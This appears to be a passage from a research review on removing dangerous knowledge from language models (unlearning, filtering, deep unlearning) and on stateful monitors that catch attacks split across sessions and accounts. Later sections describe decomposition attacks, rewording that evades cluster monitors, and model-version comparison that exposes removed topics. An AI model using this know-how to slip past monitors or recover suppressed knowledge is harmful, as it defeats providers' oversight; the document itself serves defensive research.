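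In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether unlearning can separate harmful from benign uses of the same concept. They collected 2,583 harmful answers covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, and paired each with a benign answer about the same concept. They trained models on both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Before unlearning, Qwen-2.5-3B's continuations of the harmful texts scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent cut this to 0.11, but the score for the benign texts also fell, from 0.67 to 0.18.

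None of the four methods separated the two uses as well as training only on the benign half. How well they separated them depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. The models had only just learned these texts, so the results might differ for knowledge from their original training.

Removing harmful knowledge from a model is difficult partly because benign uses draw on the same knowledge. Someone who can total a department's pay can also subtract two totals to find one person's salary. A developer can't remove a model's ability to do the second without damaging the arithmetic it needs for the first.

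Filtering has a similar problem because it discards some text unnecessarily. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. Token filtering discards less text unnecessarily, though Rathi and Radford's models still lost a little biology knowledge along with the medical knowledge.

### Vetted users and mistakes

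A provider can switch a filter off for people it trusts, as Anthropic does for the partners who use Mythos 5. Unlearning removes the knowledge for every user, including researchers with good reasons to ask. Li and colleagues suggest offering approved users the original model, but the provider would then have to run and guard two sets of weights, one of which would still contain the knowledge it wanted to remove.

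*Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that a filtered model could search only when serving trusted users. That would make the material easier to control and delete. A developer who had confined a subject to reserved weights could, in principle, restore those weights for approved users.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. Anthropic could loosen Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards after release because the knowledge was still in the model. A developer that filters too much out of the training data has to teach the model the missing material later or train it again. It has to choose what to filter before anyone can test what the finished model would do with the knowledge. Unlearning is easier to redo if the developer has kept a copy of the original weights.

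### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The inequality at the start of this section assumes that the questioner has no other source of information. But a user can paste a document into the conversation, and many chatbots can search the web. *Deep Ignorance* cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for the point that a model doesn't need to have learned something to provide it. Even if a model has never seen payroll data, a user can give it the two department totals and ask what the new hire earns.

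*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. It generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them much less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract. But circuit breaking is a form of suppression, and none of the combinations tested withstood a determined attempt to undo the suppression.

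The researchers add that a model probably gives limited help in these cases, because a person who can find the document can also read it. Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices supports this, since access to models made no clear difference on the task where everyone had the source paper. A model might still help someone who has the right documents but can't understand them or fit them together. Removal therefore protects best when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. To prevent this kind of help with published material, a provider still needs to filter the conversation.

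### Comparing two versions of a model

Unlearning can also draw attention to what it removes. Suppose an employee called Ana asks her company to delete her file from its payroll assistant. The company makes the assistant unlearn the file and releases a new version. A colleague with access to both versions asks each about all 200 employees, and the answers differ only for Ana. The colleague now knows that the company removed her file, and may learn what it contained from the old version's answers.

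The colleague has compared the two versions, just as the first colleague subtracted one payroll total from another. More precise unlearning makes the comparison more revealing because fewer unrelated answers change. If answers about other employees had also changed, Ana would be hidden among them.

The same comparison could show which hazardous topics a provider had removed. Even if the old version's filter blocked direct questions, a user could look for permitted questions that only the old version answered well. These might point to topics that the provider had never publicly identified as dangerous. A list of the removed material would reveal even more. *Deep Ignorance* released both filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the documents its filter had removed.

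Training with differential privacy would help when the provider removes a single document, because it makes a model trained with that document hard to tell apart from one trained without it, and perfect unlearning would produce exactly that pair. It would do much less for a fact that appeared in many documents, like the pay scale in the earlier example. The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw the old version when it releases the new one. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it and compare the two.

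## Deducing a removed fact from the facts that remain

Suppose a developer removes from a genealogy model the fact that Ann is Carla's grandmother, but leaves the facts that Ann is Beth's mother and that Beth is Carla's mother. A user can still deduce the removed fact by asking who Carla's mother is and then who Beth's mother is. The same kind of inference worked on the payroll system, and changing the model's weights has not prevented it here.

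Such a model fails the first section's exact test for removal because its weights still reveal who the grandmother is. To pass, it would also have to lose at least one of the two facts about mothers.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this stricter goal deep unlearning. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Carla, mother, Beth), which means that Carla's mother is Beth. A deduction rule combines triples into a new one. The example needs only one rule:

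(*X*, mother, *Y*) and (*Y*, mother, *Z*) → (*X*, grandmother, *Z*).

Let *K* be the facts the model knew at the start, *U* the facts it has lost and *R* the set of rules. Applying the rules to the remaining facts again and again, until nothing new appears, gives their deductive closure, Ω(*K* − *U*, *R*). The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* − *U*, *R*).

If the model has lost *k* itself but *k* is still in the closure, the unlearning was only superficial.

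A model that forgot everything would pass this test, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal set. Losing all the facts in a minimal set makes the target impossible to deduce, but losing only some of them does not. Carla's family has two minimal sets, each containing the grandmother fact and one of the two facts about mothers.

The first of their two measures, recall, is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost. Where there are several minimal sets, they use the one that gives the highest share:

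recall = max over *M* of |*U* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|.

The second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. If there are 20 such facts and the model has lost four, its accuracy is 0.8. A model that forgets only the grandmother fact has a recall of 1/2. Finding the best minimal set can take too much computation to be practical, so Wu and colleagues generate many at random and use the best one.

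To apply these measures, a tester needs a complete list of what the model knows. Public databases have gaps, such as listing one country as another's neighbour but not the reverse. Wu and colleagues therefore created EDU-RELAT, a dataset of 100 fictitious people in a four-generation family network. It has 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. Under one rule, if Xavier is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. In a real family Wyatt might be her stepson, so the rule is certain only within the dataset.

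They trained four models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time, with four methods. The first was gradient ascent. The second, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of the unwanted answer relative to the original model. The third, the task-vector method, overtrains a copy of the model on the fact and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The fourth, "Who's Harry Potter", also overtrains a copy, but uses it to adjust word probabilities as the model writes. The table gives the remaining accuracy when recall was at least 0.8.

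| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even with the best result, 0.77, the model lost roughly 160 of the dataset's 700 facts as a side effect of removing one. When the researchers instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, recall on the two Llama models never exceeded 0.75. Superficial unlearning was much easier, and gradient ascent achieved it with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning is harder because removing a single target can require removing more than ten facts.

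A recall of 0.8 isn't success either. By the definition of a minimal set, someone can still deduce the target if the model has lost only four-fifths of the set, unless the model also happens to have lost other facts that matter to the deduction.

The damage was greatest among facts closely related to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models did better overall, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attribute to a better grasp of how facts are connected. All four models are small by current standards and had only just learned the facts, so the exact figures may not apply to facts a leading model learned in its original training.

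### Probable inferences

EDU-RELAT's rules are certain, but one real fact often only makes another more likely. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a model that has unlearned who a company's chief executive is may still contain facts about who attends the board meetings and signs executive decisions. Each of these facts is some evidence of who holds the job.

The paper therefore uses a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules. The researchers chose 200 facts from a public database that each of two models knew, and applied five unlearning methods. They then questioned the models about related facts up to three steps away. The judge read the facts that remained, along with the questioned model's confidence in each, and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the target fact. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students.

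Unlearning looked less effective under this test than when the researchers asked only about the target. Scores are on a scale where 1 means that the target can no longer be inferred at all. Most fell by at least 20%, and more than half fell by over 30%. Some of these percentages exaggerate the difference. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so the method had hardly removed anything to begin with. The score for NPO on a Llama model, which fell from 0.690 to 0.585, is more informative.

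The judge sometimes accepted weak evidence. One model had lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building. The judge inferred the removed fact from this association. The inference is only a reasonable guess, but it could be enough for a questioner choosing between a few candidates.

### When the model does the combining

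The model may combine the facts itself, so the questioner doesn't always have to. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers without writing out any steps has presumably combined two facts internally.

Models have become much better at this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on such questions without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the questions that combined two facts and 3.9% of those that combined three. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% and 34%, although Greenblatt could not rule out that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. No model did much better than chance with four facts. Most current chatbots can also write out their reasoning before they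 answer, which makes combining facts easier. If someone asks the genealogy model directly who Carla's grandmother is, it might therefore deduce the answer it was trained to forget.

Tests with invented facts can miss a model's ability to deduce a removed fact. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with one they had learned naturally. EDU-RELAT avoids this problem because it combines facts using rules, so its results don't depend on the model's ability to reason.

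*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested unlearning with questions that require several steps. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions but 0.406 on questions that reached the same facts through two or three steps. It scored only 0.209 on reversed questions, which start from the answer and ask about the subject. A model that no longer names Beth as Carla's mother may therefore still name Carla when asked who Beth's children are.

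The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions and 0.725 on reversed questions, although training used only direct ones. But NEDS protects up to ten related facts around each target to limit damage to the model. In the genealogy model, these could include the two facts about mothers. The perfect score on multi-step questions shows that the model no longer combines the facts, but a questioner who obtains them separately can still combine them.

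### Cutting every route

A developer that knows all the routes to a fact can remove just enough of the supporting facts to break every route. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) gives a method for this. It treats people, places and things as points on a graph and facts as links between them. A route is a chain of links from the subject of the target fact to its object, and removing any one link breaks it.

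Suppose the genealogy model also contains the facts that Ann is Dan's mother and that Dan is Carla's uncle. If "uncle" means a parent's full brother, these two facts also imply that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Removing "Beth is Carla's mother" is then no longer enough to hide that conclusion, and the developer must also remove at least one of the facts about Dan.

| Link | Route | Model's confidence |
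|---|---|---|
| Ann is Beth's mother | Through Beth | 0.9 |
| Beth is Carla's mother | Through Beth | 0.6 |
| Ann is Dan's mother | Through Dan | 0.8 |
| Dan is Carla's uncle | Through Dan | 0.7 |

A set of links that breaks every route is called a cut. Wang and colleagues give each link a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, so as to preserve what the model knows best, and choose the cut with the lowest total:

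*C** = argmin over cuts *C* of Σ *c*(*t*), for all links *t* in *C*.

Here the minimum cut consists of "Beth is Carla's mother" and "Dan is Carla's uncle", with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The developer then trains the model to forget these two facts and the grandmother fact. The model can keep the other two links, which no longer lead to Carla.

If the model also stores the fact that Dan is Beth's full brother, there is a third route, from Ann to Dan to Beth to Carla. The minimum cut breaks this route too, because it removes both links to Carla. But removing "Ann is Beth's mother" and "Dan is Carla's uncle" would have broken the first two routes and left the third open. If the confidences had been different, a developer who didn't know that Dan and Beth were siblings could have chosen that cut and believed it was complete.

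The method therefore begins by searching for routes. It prompts the model about the subject and lists everything the model mentions, then adds names that a tool for reading the model's activations finds but the answer left out. It prompts the model for how each of these is related to the subject, and repeats the process from each new point up to a maximum distance. Another language model then checks whether the links in each route support the target, and multiple-choice questions test the first model's knowledge of those links.

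Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter novels, using two models with about 30 billion weights each. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes. For each route, the forgetting score is 1 if, after unlearning, the model gets any link wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise, the score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the weakest link fell. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, one of five unlearning methods they tried.

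| Model | What training removed | Facts to forget | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cuts | 236 | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
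| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cuts | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last row has a perfect score because training ruined the model, and the score counts every wrong answer as forgetting. Using the minimum cut avoided this damage and made the model forget more than training on the targets alone did.

Some of that advantage came from more training. In a separate comparison on Qwen, Wang and colleagues expanded the target-only set to 236 examples, the same number as the minimum cut. This raised the gradient-ascent score from 0.799 to 0.871, more than half the way to the minimum cut's 0.926. With all five methods, the minimum cut still scored higher, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it also changed more of the model's answers about nearby facts.

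The method can deliberately break only the routes it finds, though a cut may also break undiscovered routes that share a link with them. On Gemma the search found 1,376 valid routes, about half as many as the 2,794 in a reference graph the researchers had built from the books. On Qwen it found 2,618, compared with 3,197. As the researchers increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen fell from 0.991 to 0.729. They suggest that the search may have missed more routes to the additional targets.

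The method would probably miss some inferences even with a complete search. In the first section, a user identified Tom's father by learning that Tom's paternal grandmother, Ruth, had only one son, Daniel. The links from Tom to Ruth and from Ruth to Daniel don't by themselves establish that Daniel is Tom's father, since Ruth might have had other sons. The checker would probably reject that route, and the method would then leave both links in place.

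For a hazardous subject, the developer would have no set of novels from which to build a reference graph. The developer would also have to list the ways to deduce the forbidden conclusion, and that list would itself be dangerous.

The experiments also don't establish that the knowledge has left the weights. The score counts an answer of "Unknown" as forgetting, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would restore the facts. Success with one model may not carry over to another. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained copies of a small model on the same material in six different orders before unlearning. The model lost the original wording of the unwanted text in all six cases, but lost paraphrases of it in only two.

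### Hints scattered through the training text

Filtering the training data has a related problem, because a developer can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave sentences that hint at it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could infer the missing fact while being trained on the hints.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of its approximate distance and direction from other cities. They did the same for four more cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour. No training document named the hidden city, and the later questions included none of these documents. When asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. When asked about the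 city's local food, it gave the right answer a 57% probability against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

Another experiment trained models on documents that each recorded a single coin toss. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could correctly identify the coin's bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models from the probabilities the trained models gave to each bias. The models had evidently combined evidence from many separate documents.

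But the conditions were favourable. The training set contained about 5,000 statements on each hidden city and no irrelevant text, and the model had already learned a great deal about Paris. It had to connect a new label to a familiar place, which is easier than working out an unfamiliar procedure. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that mattered for safety. They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models.

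Later work has extended the result to other kinds of inference. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which one had produced a sample of replies. There is still little research on which facts a model will infer from others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026) notes that statistical generalisation from facts has received little attention.

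*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence that filtering can work even when related facts remain. Its filtered models scored no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer options, so any hints the filter left behind weren't enough to help them. A larger model might infer more from the same text.

Removing a whole subject should also be safer than removing one fact, because most of the supporting facts disappear with it. This fits a finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

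### Four safeguards compared

In the genealogy example, a stateless filter would block the question about Carla's grandmother but allow the two questions about mothers. A filter with memory could refuse the second question if it could link both to the same person. Suppression would only stop the model from naming the grandmother. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar view of safety training, as a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. True removal would delete the grandmother fact and enough of the supporting facts that the model could not deduce it from what remains.

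| Safeguard | What an adaptive questioner can still learn | What benign users lose | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless filter | Anything that follows from answers the filter permits one at a time | Harmless answers that look like forbidden ones | People who ask in pieces, over many conversations, learn no more about the secret than people without the model |
| Filter with memory | Anything that follows from answers the provider can't link or doesn't recognise as related | Harmless answers that would be revealing in combination, and some privacy if the provider stores their questions | The same trial with questions spread over several accounts, and a low rate of refusals for innocent users |
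| Suppression | The fact itself, if an unusual question brings it out, if supporting facts remain, or if the questioner can retrain the model | Often some accuracy on related subjects | Varied questions and deduction from other answers fail to recover the fact, and so does retraining if outsiders can obtain the weights |
| True removal | Only what the questioner can find elsewhere or supply in the prompt | The fact and at least one link in every route to it, even for vetted experts | Answers, activations and deduction do no better than guessing, and relearning takes as long as for a model that never had the knowledge |

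## Combining evidence across sessions

A filter with memory could have stopped the payroll colleague, but only if it had recorded harmless answers as well as suspicious ones, because the first total mattered only once the colleague asked for the second.

### What the record must contain

| What to record | Payroll example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer released | 412,000 for all eight employees | The request for the second total looks like a first question |
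| Who received it | The colleague | One person with both totals looks the same as two people with one each |
| What it contributed | A total that includes the new hire's pay | Every answer about pay seems equally revealing |
| Which protected result it approaches | The new hire's salary | The system can't tell how close the colleague is |
| How long the entry lasts | Until the next pay rise | The colleague can wait and ask again later |

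The record has to include answers as well as questions, because a refused request gave the colleague no total to subtract. It should also include refusals unless the auditor is simulatable, because otherwise a refusal can reveal information too.

A program can calculate what a payroll total contributes. Nobody has an equivalent of subtraction for answers in ordinary language, so someone has to decide in advance which pieces matter. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, have experts break each harmful task into components. A language model then reads the answers from each session, ignoring the user's stated reasons, and marks the components they supplied. If *v*ⱼ is a list with 1 for each component that session *j* supplied and 0 for the rest, the user's inventory is

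*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ.

A payroll task might have two components, a total that includes the new hire and a matching total that doesn't. The colleague gets the first total in one session, recorded as 10, and the second in another, recorded as 01, so the combined inventory is 11. Repeated questions and small talk don't add to the inventory. Magnet flags a user whose inventory covers a set fraction of the components of any task on the list.

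Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. These percentages imply 168 attacks, so Magnet caught only five more than the 20-message monitor, and most of the improvement came from keeping a history across sessions. But when the researchers filled the history with repeated messages, the 20-message monitor's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

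The tests covered two kinds of harm and assumed each attacker used only one account. Magnet can find only the tasks experts have listed. Its inventory never shrinks, so a payroll manager who asks about every department for legitimate reasons would eventually collect both components.

### Before or after the answer is released

An investigator who reviews the payroll log a week later can read whole sessions, check who owns each account and use the second total to understand the first. But by then the colleague knows the salary, so the investigator can only close the account and improve the rules.

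A monitor that acts before release can withhold the second total. But like an online database auditor, it can't use evidence that arrives later. On a large chatbot service, it also has to screen a huge number of conversations at once while users wait.

### From a suspicion score to a second reading

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown et al.) describes a monitor that acts before a response is released and uses traffic from every account. Comparing each request with all earlier transcripts would take too long, so the monitor handles most requests with quick calculations and rarely uses a language model to read several sessions together.

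A standard monitor begins by reading the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

An embedding model then turns the same text into a list of numbers, *e*, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor groups similar requests into clusters and stores a central point, *c*ⱼ, for each one. It assigns the new request to the closest cluster,

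*j*\* = argmax over *j* of *e* · *c*ⱼ,

or starts a new cluster if even the closest is too far away. If a million transcripts fall into a thousand clusters, the monitor makes a thousand comparisons instead of a million.

Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates, and the monitor adds up the highest few scores. Suppose the rule requires three entries above 0.3 with a total of at least 1.2. Three payroll requests from different accounts, with scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, would satisfy it. A standard monitor that blocked only scores above 0.8 would let all three through.

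When a cluster has enough evidence, a language model reads the current request with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. The monitor also uses this model when a single request looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. If neither condition applies, the request goes through.

This monitor groups requests by similarity, whereas Magnet has a list of components and works out what each answer contributed. The colleague's two questions would probably fall into the same cluster, but so would many ordinary questions from managers. A cluster also doesn't show whether its requests came from one party or from several strangers, a problem Sun and colleagues examine in their work on unlinkable identities.

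### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed cyberattack tasks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the simulation five times with fresh harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The standard and stateful monitors used the same small language model as their judge.

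| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the standard monitor had to interrupt about twice as many innocent users to catch 85% of campaigns.

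By Brown and colleagues' measure, the stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, with the number of harmful steps before a refusal falling from 37.2 to 25.4. They counted each missed campaign at its full length, so part of this improvement may come from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

About 99% of requests had almost no added delay, because they needed only a score and a cluster assignment. The rest waited while the language model read related sessions.

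The advantage over the standard monitor shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, because more harmless requests fall close to the harmful ones and a cluster becomes weaker evidence of a shared purpose. A ratio of 100 to 1 is probably far more favourable to the monitor than real traffic. The harmless conversations were also mostly routine work, so we can learn little from the simulation about false alarms among security researchers, whose legitimate requests look most like attacks.

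Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that rewording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by letting a request belong to several related clusters and by keeping only the strongest distinct evidence in each.

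Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack across accounts. The monitor was more likely to flag a request when there was more activity in other sessions, but a longer history within a single conversation stopped helping fairly early.

### A memory for each account

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark uses a simpler monitor without clusters. For each account, the monitor keeps up to 30 of the prompts that a classifier scored as most suspicious. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the saved ones and labels the user harmful or harmless.

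A list of only the latest prompts would lose a suspicious early prompt once enough harmless ones had followed it. Keeping the most suspicious prompts instead avoids this.

The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts. Adding the memory raised the score of a large general model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests a memory is most useful to a model that can infer how the saved prompts are related.

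False alarms still rose sharply when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic. The "harmless" users were also asking about WMDP subjects, which made the test harder. But the test assumed the provider could trace all of a person's prompts to one account.

### TwinGate

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume instead that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. Their system stores all traffic in one memory and judges each new request by its text alone.

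General-purpose embeddings aren't enough to link the pieces of a harmful task, because the pieces may have little in common on the surface. A question about a department's total pay and one about who joined this year use different words but could serve the same purpose. TwinGate therefore trains an encoder, a small model that produces embeddings, to place pieces of the same harmful task close together. The training pushes these harmful groups away from harmless requests but doesn't pull the harmless requests towards one another, so they stay spread out.

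If *z*ₜ is the trained embedding of the new request and *z*ⱼ that of an earlier one, TwinGate blocks the request when

max over *j* of *z*ₜ · *z*ⱼ > τ,

where τ is a threshold. One close match is enough.

This rule would block many popular harmless questions, because each new copy closely matches the last. To avoid this, a second, untrained encoder first checks whether the request means nearly the same as an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.

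Sun, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless ones. The same models split both kinds of task into pieces, so TwinGate couldn't tell them apart just by recognising a model's writing style. On tasks that weren't in its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent messages wrongly blocked over 10% of harmless requests.

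The 0.2% rate is per request, while Brown and colleagues' rates are per conversation. If errors were independent, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have about an 18% chance of having at least one blocked by mistake.

TwinGate also can't detect an attack from its first piece, because its memory holds nothing to compare it with. In one test the first block came, on average, at request 2.65, so the questioner had already received one or two answers. That would be soon enough to protect a ten-part procedure, but the payroll colleague needed only two answers. Requiring three close matches instead of one delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average and cut the share of tasks caught from 77% to 51%.

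Attackers who knew exactly how the system worked succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with about 99% without the system. Failed attempts stayed in memory and made later ones easier to recognise.

TwinGate could hold six million requests on one graphics processor before delays rose steeply. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second, that memory would fill in 100 minutes. TwinGate makes room by merging similar old entries and discarding those that have gone longest without a match. Even when attackers spread their requests as far apart as possible, it lost little accuracy when it stored 25% as many entries as there were requests. Performance declined noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. A provider would therefore need a far larger store to catch a questioner who waited for weeks.

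### Ten harmful sessions in a million

When harmful sessions are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider handles one million sessions, ten of them harmful, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag about 5,000 harmless sessions. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, only 10 of roughly 5,010 flags, or 0.2%, will be correct.

In general, let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is then

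*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Catching more attacks barely helps here, because *r* is already at its maximum. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.001% for half the flags to be correct.

The assumed rate of 0.5% is realistic for a good current monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a probe that flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them extremely long. In a separate test on successful attacks by outside experts, the probe missed at least one attack for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours.

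A provider can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small part of its harmless traffic, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate as a key measure. Precision, the share of flags that are right, can mislead because it depends on how many attacks the testers included. Magnet's published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were right and that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless scenarios, but half of its scenarios were attacks. If only one user in 100,000 were harmful, fewer than one flag in 4,000 would be right.

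Combining an account's sessions can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and all ten harmful sessions belong to one account. The provider acts only when the monitor flags at least three of an account's sessions. If false alarms are independent, the provider will act against only one or two innocent accounts. If the monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each harmful session, the provider has about a 62% chance of catching the harmful account.

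This calculation is weak because it assumes false alarms are independent across sessions. A payroll manager whose ordinary work looks suspicious on Monday will look suspicious on Tuesday too, so in practice false alarms will cluster in certain accounts. The provider would still have far fewer cases to review, but many would involve people with unusual and legitimate jobs.

Having a person review each of 5,000 flags for ten minutes would take more than 800 hours. Automatically refusing all 5,000 sessions would take almost no staff time but would interrupt thousands of innocent users. Brown and colleagues' design runs a second automatic check on flagged sessions, which helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

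Nobody outside the companies knows what share of sessions is harmful. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating how common such attacks are would require private logs from real services.

### What providers have found by joining accounts

Companies have published some cases from their own logs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude against about thirty targets worldwide. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive security. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts involved but did not specify how the attackers had divided the work among the accounts.

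The largest published cases concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy a model's abilities without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

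Many of the prompts, such as a request to act as a careful data analyst, would have seemed harmless alone. Anthropic noticed that variations of the same prompt were arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It also compared its observations with those of other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training.

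By September the campaigns had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports campaigns by seven Chinese developers and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, and it can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity.

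Distillation is easier to spot than most misuse because it needs so many similar requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested monitors on simulated campaigns that split their questions among many accounts. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught nothing. Tests that pooled accounts caught campaigns on a narrow subject in most weeks, but not campaigns that used broad collections of questions or real users' prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pooled test caught 80% of the campaigns built from one set of mathematics problems.

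False alarms were hard to keep at the intended rate because ordinary traffic changes. Thresholds that the researchers set once, using the early weeks, didn't hold that rate later. Recalculating them from the previous four weeks restored it for groups of 100 accounts but not for groups of 500. A provider therefore has to keep recent records of normal use as well as records of suspected attacks.

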